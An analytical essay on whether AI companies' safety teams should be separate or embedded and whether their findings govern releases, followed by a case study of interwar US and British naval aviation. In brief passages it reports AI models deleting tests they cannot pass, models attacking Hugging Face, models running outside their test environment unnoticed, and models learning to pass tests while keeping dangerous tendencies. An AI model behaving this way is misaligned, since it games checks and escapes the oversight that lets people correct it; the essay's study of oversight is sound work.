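# Where AI companies place their safety teams, and whether the findings decide what is released

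## What "separate" and "govern" mean for a safety team

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ safety staff to look for serious harm those models could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and to propose safeguards. Some companies have put this work in separate units, others have put it in the research and product groups that build the models, and several have moved it back and forth. The arrangement matters if it changes what a company does when its safety staff find a problem.

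Events at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made that question hard to answer in the summer of 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company split up its catastrophic-risk team at the end of July, though OpenAI denies having disbanded it. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in some work on an unreleased model, Astra, on safety grounds. If restraint depends on a separate team, a pause so soon after the reported split is unexpected. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision.

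### Frontier models, safety teams and deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Such models are general-purpose, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model may draft a contract, write software and explain a laboratory procedure. Because the most capable models change every few months, lawmakers have turned to measurable thresholds. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, including any later rounds. This threshold is a proxy for capability, and two models on opposite sides of it could be equally dangerous.

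A safety team spends much of its time testing whether a model can do particular dangerous things, how easily its safeguards fail, and whether it behaves as its developers intended. The team compares the results with the company's safety framework, the published rules that set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. A safety finding is a result that bears on whether, when or how the company should train, use or release a model.

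Safety teams' findings seldom prove that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI likewise said in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its most serious threshold for hacking ability. Such findings are much more open to dispute than a crack in a wing, so a good deal depends on who argues over them and who hears the argument.

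The decision may concern external or internal deployment. External deployment means making a model available to customers or the public. Internal deployment means using it inside the company, including in tests and research, before release or without ever releasing it. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release.

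Using a model internally can carry more risk than releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which companies keep for their own researchers. An internal model may also have permission to change the company's code or start new training runs, which no customer's chatbot has. Users and journalists notice when a released model misbehaves, but outsiders learn about an internal model's misbehavior only if the company tells them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on release.

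The meaning of "deploy" is unsettled too. In SB 53, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, so a company can truthfully say it has not deployed a model that hundreds of its engineers use every day. By contrast, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on internal deployment, concluded that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than public release. SB 53 has separate rules for internal use. Large developers must review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and must send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks of internal use.

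### The five parts of placement

The usual labels for a safety team, "separate" and "embedded", describe whom it reports to. A separate team's managers do not answer to the people responsible for building or selling the model. An embedded team works inside the research or product group that builds the model, and answers to it. A full description of a team's placement also includes its members' careers, its budget, its access to information and what it has the right to decide.

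Corporate auditors have the strictest version of a separate reporting line. In the scheme that *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies to AI companies, an internal audit unit checks the work of everyone else who manages risk, is independent of management and reports directly to the governing body, usually the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists as one limitation that senior management can capture such a unit. An auditor who formally reports to the board may still depend on the chief executive for their current job and their next one.

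It therefore matters who hires, grades and promotes the team's members, and where they expect to be working in five years. A safety researcher who hopes to lead a model-building group has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who lead one now, while a researcher with no prospects outside the safety department has an incentive to keep finding problems that justify the department.

Budget covers money, staff positions and computing power. Testing a frontier model means running it many times on chips that researchers and paying customers also want. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Under the OpenAI rules reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive or a delegate makes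 the final decision on deployment and also provides the resources for carrying out the safety framework. The person who can reject the safety team's advice therefore also controls how much testing informs it.

Access to information covers which version of the model the team sees, how early, and with which records. A team that receives only the finished model, already trained to refuse dangerous requests, will struggle to measure what the model could do without that training. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that the quality of an audit depends on such access, and also discusses the difficulty of protecting secrets while keeping the auditors independent.

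A unit's decision right is what it may do with its finding: advise, demand a formal answer, or stop the activity. This right can differ between activities at the same company. For launches, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives an internal Safety Advisory Group only a right to advise. The group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership may approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. For OpenAI's own training runs, staff have something close to a right to stop the activity. When the monitoring system raises an alert of the highest priority, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot.

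An engineer embedded in a product team may have the authority to stop a release, while a separate safety department with a direct line to the board may only be able to argue against it. Any comparison therefore needs to record who can stop a release separately from where the safety team sits, so that it doesn't attribute the effects of a veto to separation.

An invented company, Larkfield, shows how the parts can diverge. It has a team of nine people who test its models for biological dangers.

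| Part of placement | Arrangement at Larkfield | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The team's head answers to a committee of the board | Separate |
| Careers | Members come on two-year loan from the research division, which decides their promotions | Embedded |
| Budget | The board pays salaries; the head of research allots computing time | Mixed |
| Access to information | Members sit with the training staff and see every intermediate version | Embedded |
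| Decision right | The team advises; a launch committee decides | Neither: a team of either kind could have this right |

Larkfield's chief executive could tell a reporter that the safety team is independent, and the organization chart would support that claim. The head of research cannot order its nine members to soften a report, but can give them only half the computing time they asked for in the month before a launch, and will help decide their promotions the following year.

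### When a finding governs a decision

A finding governs a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Consulting the safety team is not enough, because a launch committee can invite the team to every meeting, ignore its sound warnings and do what it was going to do anyway. A finding can also govern a release without being correct, as when a false alarm delays a model by a month.

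Nobody can rerun a launch without the finding, so we have to judge whether the finding changed the launch from indirect evidence. The most useful evidence is a written plan that predates the finding and includes a date. The next most useful evidence is when the change was made, what the company gave up by making it, and whether anything else happened that would have forced the same change.

That last check can mislead when a decision has more than one reason behind it. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August 2026: the test results on Astra, and an earlier incident in which other OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If each reason alone would have been enough, the slowdown would have happened with either one removed, and applying the check mechanically would lead to the absurd conclusion that neither governed anything. It makes more sense to remove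 both together and ask whether the slowdown would still have happened, though it may be impossible to determine how much each reason contributed.

A written rule may also help safety findings govern a company's decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Such a rule takes effect only when somebody produces a finding that triggers it, but that finding may then govern without a powerful team behind it. This is one possible explanation for the puzzle of that summer.

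A finding can have one of four outcomes, and Larkfield can illustrate each. On a Monday, one of its testers discovers that a new model, due for release on Thursday, will coach a patient amateur through growing a dangerous bacterium.

In the worst case, the finding goes *unheard*. The tester files a report in a tracking system that the launch committee does not read, and the model is released. The finding is *overruled* if the committee reads the report, decides that a textbook would help the amateur about as much as the model would, and releases the model unchanged. The committee may still be right, because "overruled" describes only what happened to the finding.

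With *conditions added*, the model is still released, but with a filter on certain biology questions and full access only for laboratories that Larkfield has vetted. Ziosi and colleagues list several real arrangements of this sort, including gradual release and restricted access. Conditions range from a sentence in the user manual to a refusal to serve most customers, so the label means little without knowing the specific condition. Finally, the model is *held back* if the committee cancels Thursday's launch and will not set a new date until the test results change. Suspending a training run or withdrawing a model already on the market also counts as holding back.

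A finding did not govern a release if it went unheard or the committee overruled it. For the other outcomes, it is still an open question whether the company would have done the same thing without the finding. For example, companies added safeguards to their models in 2025 after inconclusive weapons tests. These safeguards look like conditions added in response to a finding, but they show that the finding governed only if the companies would not have added them anyway.

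### Delays that look like caution, and findings that leave no trace

Suppose Larkfield's new data center is six weeks late and the company cannot serve the customers it expects. It postpones the launch and announces that it is taking extra time for safety tests. The team does run the tests and finds a problem, but the finding did not govern the date, because the launch would have slipped by the same six weeks without it. An outsider might detect this by checking whether the delay ends when the safety work finishes or when the chips arrive. It also helps to check whether the company paused anything its customers could not see, such as internal research, since such a pause earns little public credit and sets the company back considerably.

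SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It is less clear whether it would be misleading to describe the tests accurately but leave out the data center.

A finding can also take effect so early that no one has to argue about it. Suppose a safety researcher embedded in the model team notices in the third week of training that the model has learned to delete tests it cannot pass. She shows the engineer at the next desk, they change how training rewards the model, and the behavior disappears. Months later, the launch committee has nothing to discuss. Someone looking only at the release decision would conclude that the safety function did nothing. But her finding governed the decision about how to train the model, and the outcome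 of that decision was "conditions added".

Safety engineers in other industries would regard this as the best result. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard ranking of protective measures, which puts safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to the user last, because guards can fail and users may not follow instructions. The ranking applies imperfectly to AI, because techniques for removing a harmful ability from a trained model suppress it in most situations, but a determined user can often bring it back with clever prompts or further training. A finding that leads to such a repair has still governed, even if the repair does not last.

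Quiet corrections of this kind distort the public record. Refusals, resignations and leaked memos come from disputes, which are more likely where a safety team is separate from the builders. A count of known clashes would therefore tend to make separate units look better and miss much of what embedded teams achieve. This bias could also become an excuse, because anyone can claim successes that nobody saw. An embedded team's claim is credible when it has dated evidence, such as a test result from before the change, a record of the change and a test result from after.

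The air arms of the United States and Britain between the world wars serve as test cases because they were new specialist bodies whose findings threatened the plans of their parent organizations. Their placement varied by service, and the Second World War tested many of their findings.

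## The case for a separate unit and the case for an embedded one

Supporters of separate and embedded safety teams each have a plausible worry about the other arrangement. Those who want a separate unit worry mainly that if safety staff work beside the model builders, someone will water down a finding before it reaches anyone who can act on it. Those who want embedded staff worry that a separate unit will report a problem too late or never find it.

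### The argument for separation

OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one executive in July 2026, and critics objected. In the summary given by TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), they argued that a safety team inside research is less independent than a separate one, and would find it harder to hold up or stop a product. A critical newsletter, AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, traced the new chain of command: the safety teams answer to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, and Glaese answers to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Spelled out, the critics' argument has four steps:

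1. Companies reward the people who build models for shipping them.
2. Evaluators who answer to those people will soften or drop findings that threaten a launch.
3. A separate reporting line removes that pressure.
4. Findings therefore reach the decider intact, and govern the decision.

Missing a launch date hurts the builders immediately and for certain, while the harm from a dangerous release may never happen and would fall mostly on other people. This pushes them toward launching even though a disaster could damage their reputations and drive away customers, and even though many of them worry about AI as much as the safety staff do. The pace of work adds to the pressure. In a memo that Wired obtained and TraeAI reposted, Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly as a result. David Robinson, who led the safety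 reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and wrote in The Atlantic that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. That supports the claim about incentives, but it also suggests that reorganizing the company might not change them.

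The claim that evaluators soften their findings can sound insulting, because many safety researchers took the job out of fear of what AI could do, and some have left in public protest. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned, he said that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Someone like him seems unlikely to hide a result to please a manager.

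An evaluator can soften a finding without being dishonest, though. Suppose that in a test at Larkfield, the invented company, 4 of 12 amateurs manage to grow the bacterium with the model's help. "A third of the amateurs succeeded" and "most amateurs failed even with the model's help" are both accurate. An evaluator who shares an office and a launch bonus with the builders may come to favor the milder sentence without noticing. There is little public evidence that this happens at AI companies. The closest is a farewell message from Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025. TechBriefly (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Cunningham described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and informal promotion. Cunningham's field was economics, so the message shows at most that analysts elsewhere in the company felt similar pressure.

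The weakest step in the case for a separate unit is the claim that a separate reporting line removes the pressure. Both lines usually lead to the chief executive, and other departments have interests too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish about risk. Miles Brundage, who led a separate unit there called AGI Readiness, resigned in October 2024 partly to gain more independence and more freedom to publish, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. A company can also deny a unit resources without telling it what to write. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, but the team got around 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation.

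Defenders of separation can answer that these units were never fully separate, and that a company should complete the separation by giving the unit its own budget and protecting its members' careers. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that a separate reporting line does little by itself.

Decision-makers may not act on a safety finding even when it reaches them undistorted. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made this point in Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, days after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team. Ball wrote that safety-focused teams had raised the problems that destroyed the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and that others ignored them partly because they saw safety as a discrete box to check. TNW's August article on Preparedness, OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team, describes the same weakness in a central safety function, where warnings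 can end up being filed without being acted on.

A commenter on Hyperdimensional replied that the shuttle cases show the danger of ignoring a safety team, not that having no team is safer. The commenter is right, and Challenger supports Ball even less than that. The engineers who argued against the launch worked for the company that made the booster rockets. In 1986, the presidential commission on the accident complained of a "silent safety program" and found that the safety offices at two NASA centers answered to the organizations they had to check. The builders raised the alarm while the embedded safety offices stayed quiet, so the case doesn't fully support either side.

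### The argument for embedding

Chen defended the 2026 merger by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Ball had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier, noting that Meta and Google DeepMind had also moved safety staff into research or engineering teams. The case rests on three claims:

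1. Safety staff who work near the builders see more, and see it earlier.
2. Builders trust colleagues more than they trust inspectors.
3. A finding made during training is cheaper to act on than one made at launch.

An episode at OpenAI illustrates the advantage of being close to a model's development, but it is better evidence for early access than for any particular reporting line. The company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, and they ran into failures that its standard pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI says in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused access, built new tests and added monitoring that follows a model's whole course of action, then restored limited access. Extended use exposed the failures, and a separate unit with the same access could have watched the same runs.

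Working closely with one team can also narrow what safety specialists see. Suppose one embedded specialist at Larkfield finds that a model can plan the production of a toxin, while another, on a different team, finds that it can break into the ordering systems of laboratory suppliers. Either result alone might look tolerable, so somebody has to consider them together. TNW was concerned that after the reported split of the Preparedness team, no single team would have a complete view of the risks. OpenAI answered that its leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to one head of safety, Saachi Jain.

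Separate teams can also miss risks. Ball cites the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, where safety staff concentrated on regulatory compliance and policing employees and so lost sight of the overall risk. Ball acknowledges that both disasters had several causes. More recently, TNW reports that OpenAI's models operated outside their test environment for months before anyone noticed, while Preparedness was still a single team.

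Ball's central claim about trust is that a separate safety team works as a kind of internal regulator, so engineers and managers develop an "us vs. them" attitude and discount even its legitimate warnings. Ball quotes Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist, on how large safety departments turn safety into "a bureaucratic accountability to non-operational people". In 2024 Aaron Holmes of The Information wrote that several AI safety experts thought walling off OpenAI's Superalignment team might have been a mistake all along, partly for this reason. Holmes also granted that critics of the new structure had a point, since it appeared to put more power directly under the chief executive, Sam Altman.

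A reader of Ball's essay objected that the analogy fails because Superalignment was a research project on how to control very powerful models, not a watchdog. People wouldn't resent the team for inspecting them if it didn't inspect anyone. Ball replied that the team seemed to regard the whole company as accountable to it, and the essay cites Leike's demand, made as he left, that OpenAI become a "safety-first" company. But that demand is poor evidence of how the team had behaved while it had influence.

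Another reader argued that a company can have both a dedicated team and a whole-company approach, and that one significant contribution that embedded staff would have missed would justify the team. Ball did not object to employing safety specialists, and the essay calls some centralized oversight essential. The remaining disagreement, narrower than the rhetoric suggests, is about how much a company should rely on a specialist team and whether that team should also police everyone else.

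Trust creates another difficulty, which Ball does not discuss. A builder who shows a colleague a worrying result may expect her to keep it between them. Often this does no harm, because they can fix the problem that afternoon. It does harm when the only adequate fix, such as abandoning a month of training, would need a senior manager's approval.

The best argument for embedding is that the team can find problems early, when they are easier and cheaper to fix. In the third week of a training run, engineers can change what the training rewards and carry on. By launch, the company has spent the computing time, booked the announcement and promised the model to customers, so acting on the same finding would meet much more resistance. The shorter release cycles Chen described strengthen this argument, because a team that starts work at the end of a shorter cycle has less time to find anything.

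Some dangers, however, only appear once engineers have finished the model and connected it to tools. Early repairs can also hide a problem. If builders adjust training until a test stops showing it, the model may learn to pass the test while keeping the dangerous tendency. The usual answer is that companies can embed safety staff early and still run a final check, and that the early findings help the final testers decide where to look. Robinson similarly wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants and busy airports, where redundant systems catch human errors, according to The News International. Such redundancy requires a second team to repeat the first team's tests, even though the repetition is wasteful on an ordinary day.

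### A simple model of the two arguments

Take a real problem in a model that a company plans to release. For a finding about it to govern the decision, four things must happen. Someone must find the problem, the report must reach the decider intact, it must arrive in time, and the decider must act on it. The chance that the finding governs is the product of the four chances:

chance of governing = found × reported intact × received in time × acted on

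The numbers in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the arguments fit together.

| Step | Separate unit | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Reported intact | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Received in time | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Acted on, if the team can only advise | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of governing | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Chance of governing if the team can stop the release, which raises "acted on" to 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

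The separate unit finds fewer problems and reports them later, but its reports reach decision-makers intact. The embedded team finds nearly every problem, but half of its findings are lost or softened along the way. With these numbers, the two placements perform almost equally, and about seven in eight findings do not decide what is released under either one.

A right to stop the release multiplies both results by 2.25, a far larger effect than moving the team. That multiplier is just the ratio of the two values chosen here, 0.9 and 0.4, so it isn't evidence about real companies. The last factor is 0.9 rather than 1 because staff who can stop a launch may still hesitate to do it.

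The ranking of the two placements is sensitive to how often embedded evaluators soften their findings. If the embedded team's chance of reporting its findings intact falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the chance that those findings govern the release drops to 0.09, against 0.13 for the separate unit. With a right to stop the release, the figures are 0.19 for the embedded team and 0.29 for the separate unit. The separate unit ranks higher once the embedded team's chance of reporting intact falls below 0.45. Nobody has measured that chance at any AI company to within 0.05, or probably to within 0.3, so the ranking is uncertain.

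A company might also try to combine the advantages of both. A team with the separate unit's protection (0.9 for reporting intact) and the embedded team's access (0.9 for finding and 0.8 for timing) would have a 0.26 chance of governing even if it could only advise, about double the chance of either type alone. Ball would presumably doubt that such a team could last, because builders who see its members as inspectors will stop showing them things.

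### How the four chances depend on one another

That doubt points to the model's main weakness, which is that it makes it easy to change one chance and leave the others alone, when in practice they affect one another. Multiplying them is still valid if each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. But suppose a separate unit gains the right to stop releases, and builders respond by guarding their early results, so that the unit's chance of finding a problem falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Its chance of governing a release is then 0.15, barely above the 0.13 it had without the right.

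Evaluators who expect managers to reject a strong recommendation may write a weaker one, or stop looking for problems that nobody will fix. Fear of losing their jobs can have both effects. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their colleagues had become afraid to speak. They added that safety staff rely on close work with outside experts and no longer know what the rules allow. If they are right, the company will find fewer problems and hear less about the ones it finds. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a breach of trust over sensitive information and denied that they were about safety concerns or speaking out. The remaining staff could be afraid to speak whichever account is correct, because their fear depends on what they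 believe about the dismissals.

A more serious problem is that a team can have an excellent record of small repairs and still have almost no influence when a release is at stake, which an average would hide. An embedded team might pass on nine in ten of its minor findings intact, but only one in ten of those that would delay a launch. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is still 0.5 and the team's overall chance of governing is still 0.14, but its chance is only 0.03 for the findings that would delay a launch.

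The model also doesn't account for false alarms. A team that objected to every launch would score very well because it would find every problem, but the company would learn to ignore the team or would stop releasing anything.

### Three predictions

These arguments lead to three predictions that history can test.

1. Separation works without a decision right. If pressure from builders is what mainly spoils findings, a separate unit that can only advise should still get conditions added, or releases held back, more often than an embedded team that can only advise. The prediction fails if separate units produce clear warnings and their superiors routinely overrule them.

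2. Dissolving a separate unit makes findings count for less. After the change, the same organization should leave more findings unheard or overrule more of them. OpenAI's pause on Astra, so soon after the reported split, counts against this, but only weakly. People who learned their habits in the old unit don't lose them in a week, and the effect on careers may take years to show.

3. Decision rights and careers predict outcomes better than the reporting line does. Two units with similar reporting lines should get very different results if only one of them can stop the activity, or if only one offers its members a future after an unwelcome report. Two units that match on both points should get similar results wherever they sit on the organization chart. Separation may still help under this prediction, provided that it helps less than the other two.

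## Naval aviation in the United States and Britain, 1918-1941

When the First World War ended, Britain's Royal Navy led the world in flying aircraft from ships. It had introduced the first torpedo plane and the first aircraft carrier. By 1941 the American and Japanese navies had overtaken it, and British carriers still flew fabric-covered biplanes. The historians Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles compared the British and American navies in *American and British Aircraft Carrier Development, 1919–1941* (1999). According to Irwin (2000, *Book Reviews*), the book's central point is that Britain lost its lead because the government merged the navy's aircraft and pilots into a new service, the Royal Air Force (RAF), in April 1918. The US Navy kept its flyers and gave them their own bureau in 1921.

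The four outcomes need a small adjustment in this section, because the flyers mostly urged their navy to do something new, while safety staff mostly warn against a plan. "Conditions added" means the navy kept its plan but changed part of it, and "held back" means it stopped or abandoned the plan.

### The Bureau of Aeronautics

The US Navy's leaders at first opposed creating an aviation bureau, and in August 1919 they demoted the aviation division to a section of a planning office. ibiblio's *Bureau of Aeronautics*, a chapter from an administrative history of the Navy Department, attributes their change of mind to General Billy Mitchell of the Army Air Service, whose campaign for an independent air force threatened to take the navy's planes away. Captain William Moffett, the director of naval aviation, told Congress in 1921 that the existing system wasted time. He had to send requests through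 the chief of naval operations, the navy's senior officer, and the bureaus that supplied engines and planes had other work that might interest them more.

Congress created the Bureau of Aeronautics on July 12, 1921, and Moffett, now a rear admiral, ran it for almost twelve years. The act, available on govinfo, the US government's archive of laws, placed the bureau directly under the secretary of the navy, a civilian, and gave its orders the same force as the secretary's own. The bureaus that built ships and guns had no authority over it. In 1926 Congress added an assistant secretary for aeronautics, but the Naval History and Heritage Command's *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995* lists that post as vacant from June 1932 to September 1941. The bureau ordered several of its best planes during those nine years, so having an assistant secretary seems to have mattered little.

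The bureau also had its own money. The act gave it the aviation funds that other bureaus had not yet spent. According to *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011), the bureau later drew up the navy's budget for buying and maintaining aircraft, training crews and doing research. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) points out that control of this money protected small but necessary projects, such as better engines and the gear that stops a landing plane, from yearly budget fights.

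However, the flyers still had the careers of ordinary naval officers. They came to the bureau from the fleet and returned to the fleet after their tours. The bureau controlled their training and had some influence over their promotion, but they competed for rank with everyone else. The 1921 act also made sure that the bureau's staff could fly or at least knew what flying involved. Its chief had to qualify as a pilot or observer within a year. No more than 30% of the other officers in each grade below admiral who failed to qualify in that time could stay.

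This rotation gave the bureau good access to information. Its officers had recently served on the ships that would carry the planes, and would soon serve on them again. They were also often friends with engineers at the aircraft companies, and Hone and colleagues describe the two groups exchanging information quickly and informally.

The US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics could choose the navy's planes but could only advise on the purpose of its carriers. A general order of August 1921 put the bureau in charge of designing, building and repairing aircraft, and required other bureaus to do some of their aviation work to its satisfaction. On operations, it only had to supply the information that the chief of naval operations requested. New ship designs went to the General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the secretary of the navy. Naval aviators did not get the voice they wanted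 in high-level planning until 1943.

### The law on who could command a carrier

Ambitious officers avoid a specialty that offers no advancement. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Roaring Twenties* mentions naval flyers' frustration with their limited careers and lack of commands. The 1921 act required that flying officers command flying units, but it exempted aircraft carriers and other ships. A battleship officer who had never flown could therefore command a carrier, a post its pilots might have hoped for.

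In November 1925 a board appointed by President Coolidge and chaired by the banker Dwight Morrow recommended reserving aviation commands for flyers. Congress did so in an act of June 24, 1926, which the House had passed in April by 298 votes to 39, according to Voteview's *69th Congress > House > Vote 38*. Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017) notes that the act superseded a 1921 rule for the ships and stations the act covered. According to HistoryCentral's summary, command of air stations, flying schools and tactical flight units went to naval aviators (pilots). Command of carriers and their support ships went to naval aviators or naval aviation observers, who were trained to scout and direct gunfire from a plane but did not have to know how to fly one.

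Later accounts often get this law slightly wrong. Van Tol dates it to 1925, the year of the Morrow report. Mayer (2019), in *Incubate Innovation*, quotes a claim that only pilots could command a carrier. The observer option let the navy bring in experienced senior officers immediately, instead of waiting two decades for its young pilots to become captains. Moffett qualified as an observer, and so did Captain Joseph Reeves, who did more than anyone to work out how to use carriers in battle.

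*Winning the Next War* (1991), by the political scientist Stephen Rosen, uses the carrier as a leading case for a general theory of military innovation. Rosen argued that peacetime change starts when respected senior officers develop a new theory of how to win and create a promotion path that lets younger officers practice the new way of fighting and still reach high command. He thought this takes about a generation because it depends on how fast those younger officers rise. He rejected the view that armed services change mainly when civilians force them to, with help from a maverick inside the service. Moffett, who had commanded a battleship, fits Rosen's description of a respected insider much better than Mitchell does.

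The law seems to have drawn ambitious officers into aviation. William Halsey, later one of the best-known admirals of the Pacific war, qualified as a pilot in 1935 at 52 and then took command of the carrier *Saratoga*. In a history of American carrier forces, Edwards describes Halsey and Ernest King, who commanded the whole navy during the war, as latecomers, a group who often took up aviation to advance their careers. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, only two admirals had spent their careers in aviation. Rosen's theory predicts such a delay, but the delay also makes the theory hard to test, because the war came before the new career path had produced many admirals.

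The origin of the law is a problem for Rosen's theory too. A civilian board recommended the new career path and Congress enacted it, though Moffett and other officers had lobbied hard for it. The case looks more like a joint effort by insiders and civilians than a clear example of either theory.

### From war games to the flight deck

The Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, trained officers partly by having them fight imaginary battles with model fleets. Its president after the First World War, Admiral William Sims, insisted that the rules of these games match real data. The faculty corresponded with flyers and the Bureau of Aeronautics, which supplied projections of what aircraft would be able to do. The college then used lessons from exercises at sea to revise the rules.

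Van Tol writes that, years before the United States had a large carrier, the games suggested that carriers strike in pulses. A battleship can fire continuously, but a carrier must recover, refuel and rearm its planes before it can strike again. The games also suggested that the side that strikes first may destroy the other's carriers and face no reply, so the number of planes a carrier can put in the air at once matters most.

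Reeves, who had headed the college's tactics department, got the chance to apply this in 1925, when Moffett sent him to *Langley*, the navy's first carrier, a converted coal ship. Its officers doubted that it could safely carry more than 12 planes, as Mayer notes. The bottleneck was landing. British crews in the mid-1920s took each plane down to the hangar before the next one landed, which took around five minutes. Naval Gazing's *Carrier Design and Organizational Structure* (2024), a blog post that draws on Friedman's research, works out the consequence. If planes return with 20 minutes of fuel to spare, the last one must land within 20 minutes of the first:

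planes that can land = (fuel reserve ÷ time between landings) + 1

In 20 minutes, a carrier can land 5 planes if they come in five minutes apart, or 41 if they come in 30 seconds apart. A carrier with slow landings therefore gains little from a bigger hangar if it wants to launch all its planes together.

Reeves had the deck crew push each plane forward as soon as it stopped and park it near the bow, behind a wire barrier that protected the parked planes from any that failed to stop. The pilots protested with good reason. On a clear deck, a pilot who missed the stopping wires could fly off and try again, but on Reeves's deck that pilot would hit the barrier or the planes parked behind it. Reeves went ahead despite the protests, and *Langley*'s capacity rose to at least 42 planes. In a 1928 exercise, it launched 35 of them in seven minutes.

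The outcome was "conditions added", and there is good evidence that the finding governed, because we have figures from before and after a change that we can date. It helped that Reeves both brought the finding from Newport and had the authority to act on it. The finding also affected ship design, which is a harder test because Reeves did not control it. Hone and colleagues report that the designers of *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, the large carriers under construction in 1937, planned them for the pattern of flying pioneered on *Langley*.

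The pilots' protest was a safety finding in the ordinary sense. Reeves overruled it, although the barrier addressed part of their objection. According to HistoryCentral, the Bureau of Aeronautics reported on June 16, 1926, that the barrier had kept landing planes from crashing into parked ones. Congress reserved carrier commands for flyers eight days later, so the new promotion path can't explain what happened on *Langley*.

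### The raid on the Panama Canal

The navy tested its ideas about carriers in annual exercises called fleet problems, which pitted one part of the fleet against another. For the 1929 exercise it had two much larger carriers, *Saratoga* and *Lexington*. The navy had begun building both as battle cruisers, fast ships with battleship guns, and converted them after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of its fleet. Reeves took *Saratoga* away from the battleships, slipped past the defenders and launched 83 planes in a mock attack on the Panama Canal.

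The raid achieved complete surprise, and senior admirals praised it. But *Saratoga* was counted as sunk several times after the launch, as Mayer acknowledges. The exercise therefore gave the navy evidence that a carrier could do great damage far from the battleships but might not survive the mission. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, writes that official reports focused more on the operational shortcomings than on the implications for strategy. A successful mock attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932 received the same cautious treatment.

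Fleet problems did change the navy's aircraft. In 1931 the navy approved the design of a carrier, *Ranger*, that was too small for the torpedo planes of the time, whose potential then seemed very limited. Further exercises suggested that torpedo planes working with bombers and fighters could threaten even the largest ships, and in 1934 the bureau asked manufacturers for a new one. Hone and colleagues say that advances in engines also encouraged the bureau, so the exercises alone may not have been enough. Still, the 1931 design is a written record of what the navy planned before that finding, and the navy changed its plans within three years. The torpedo plane the bureau chose from the 1934 competition could fly 700 miles with a thousand-pound load, and the one from its 1939 competition could fly 1,200 miles with 1,600 pounds.

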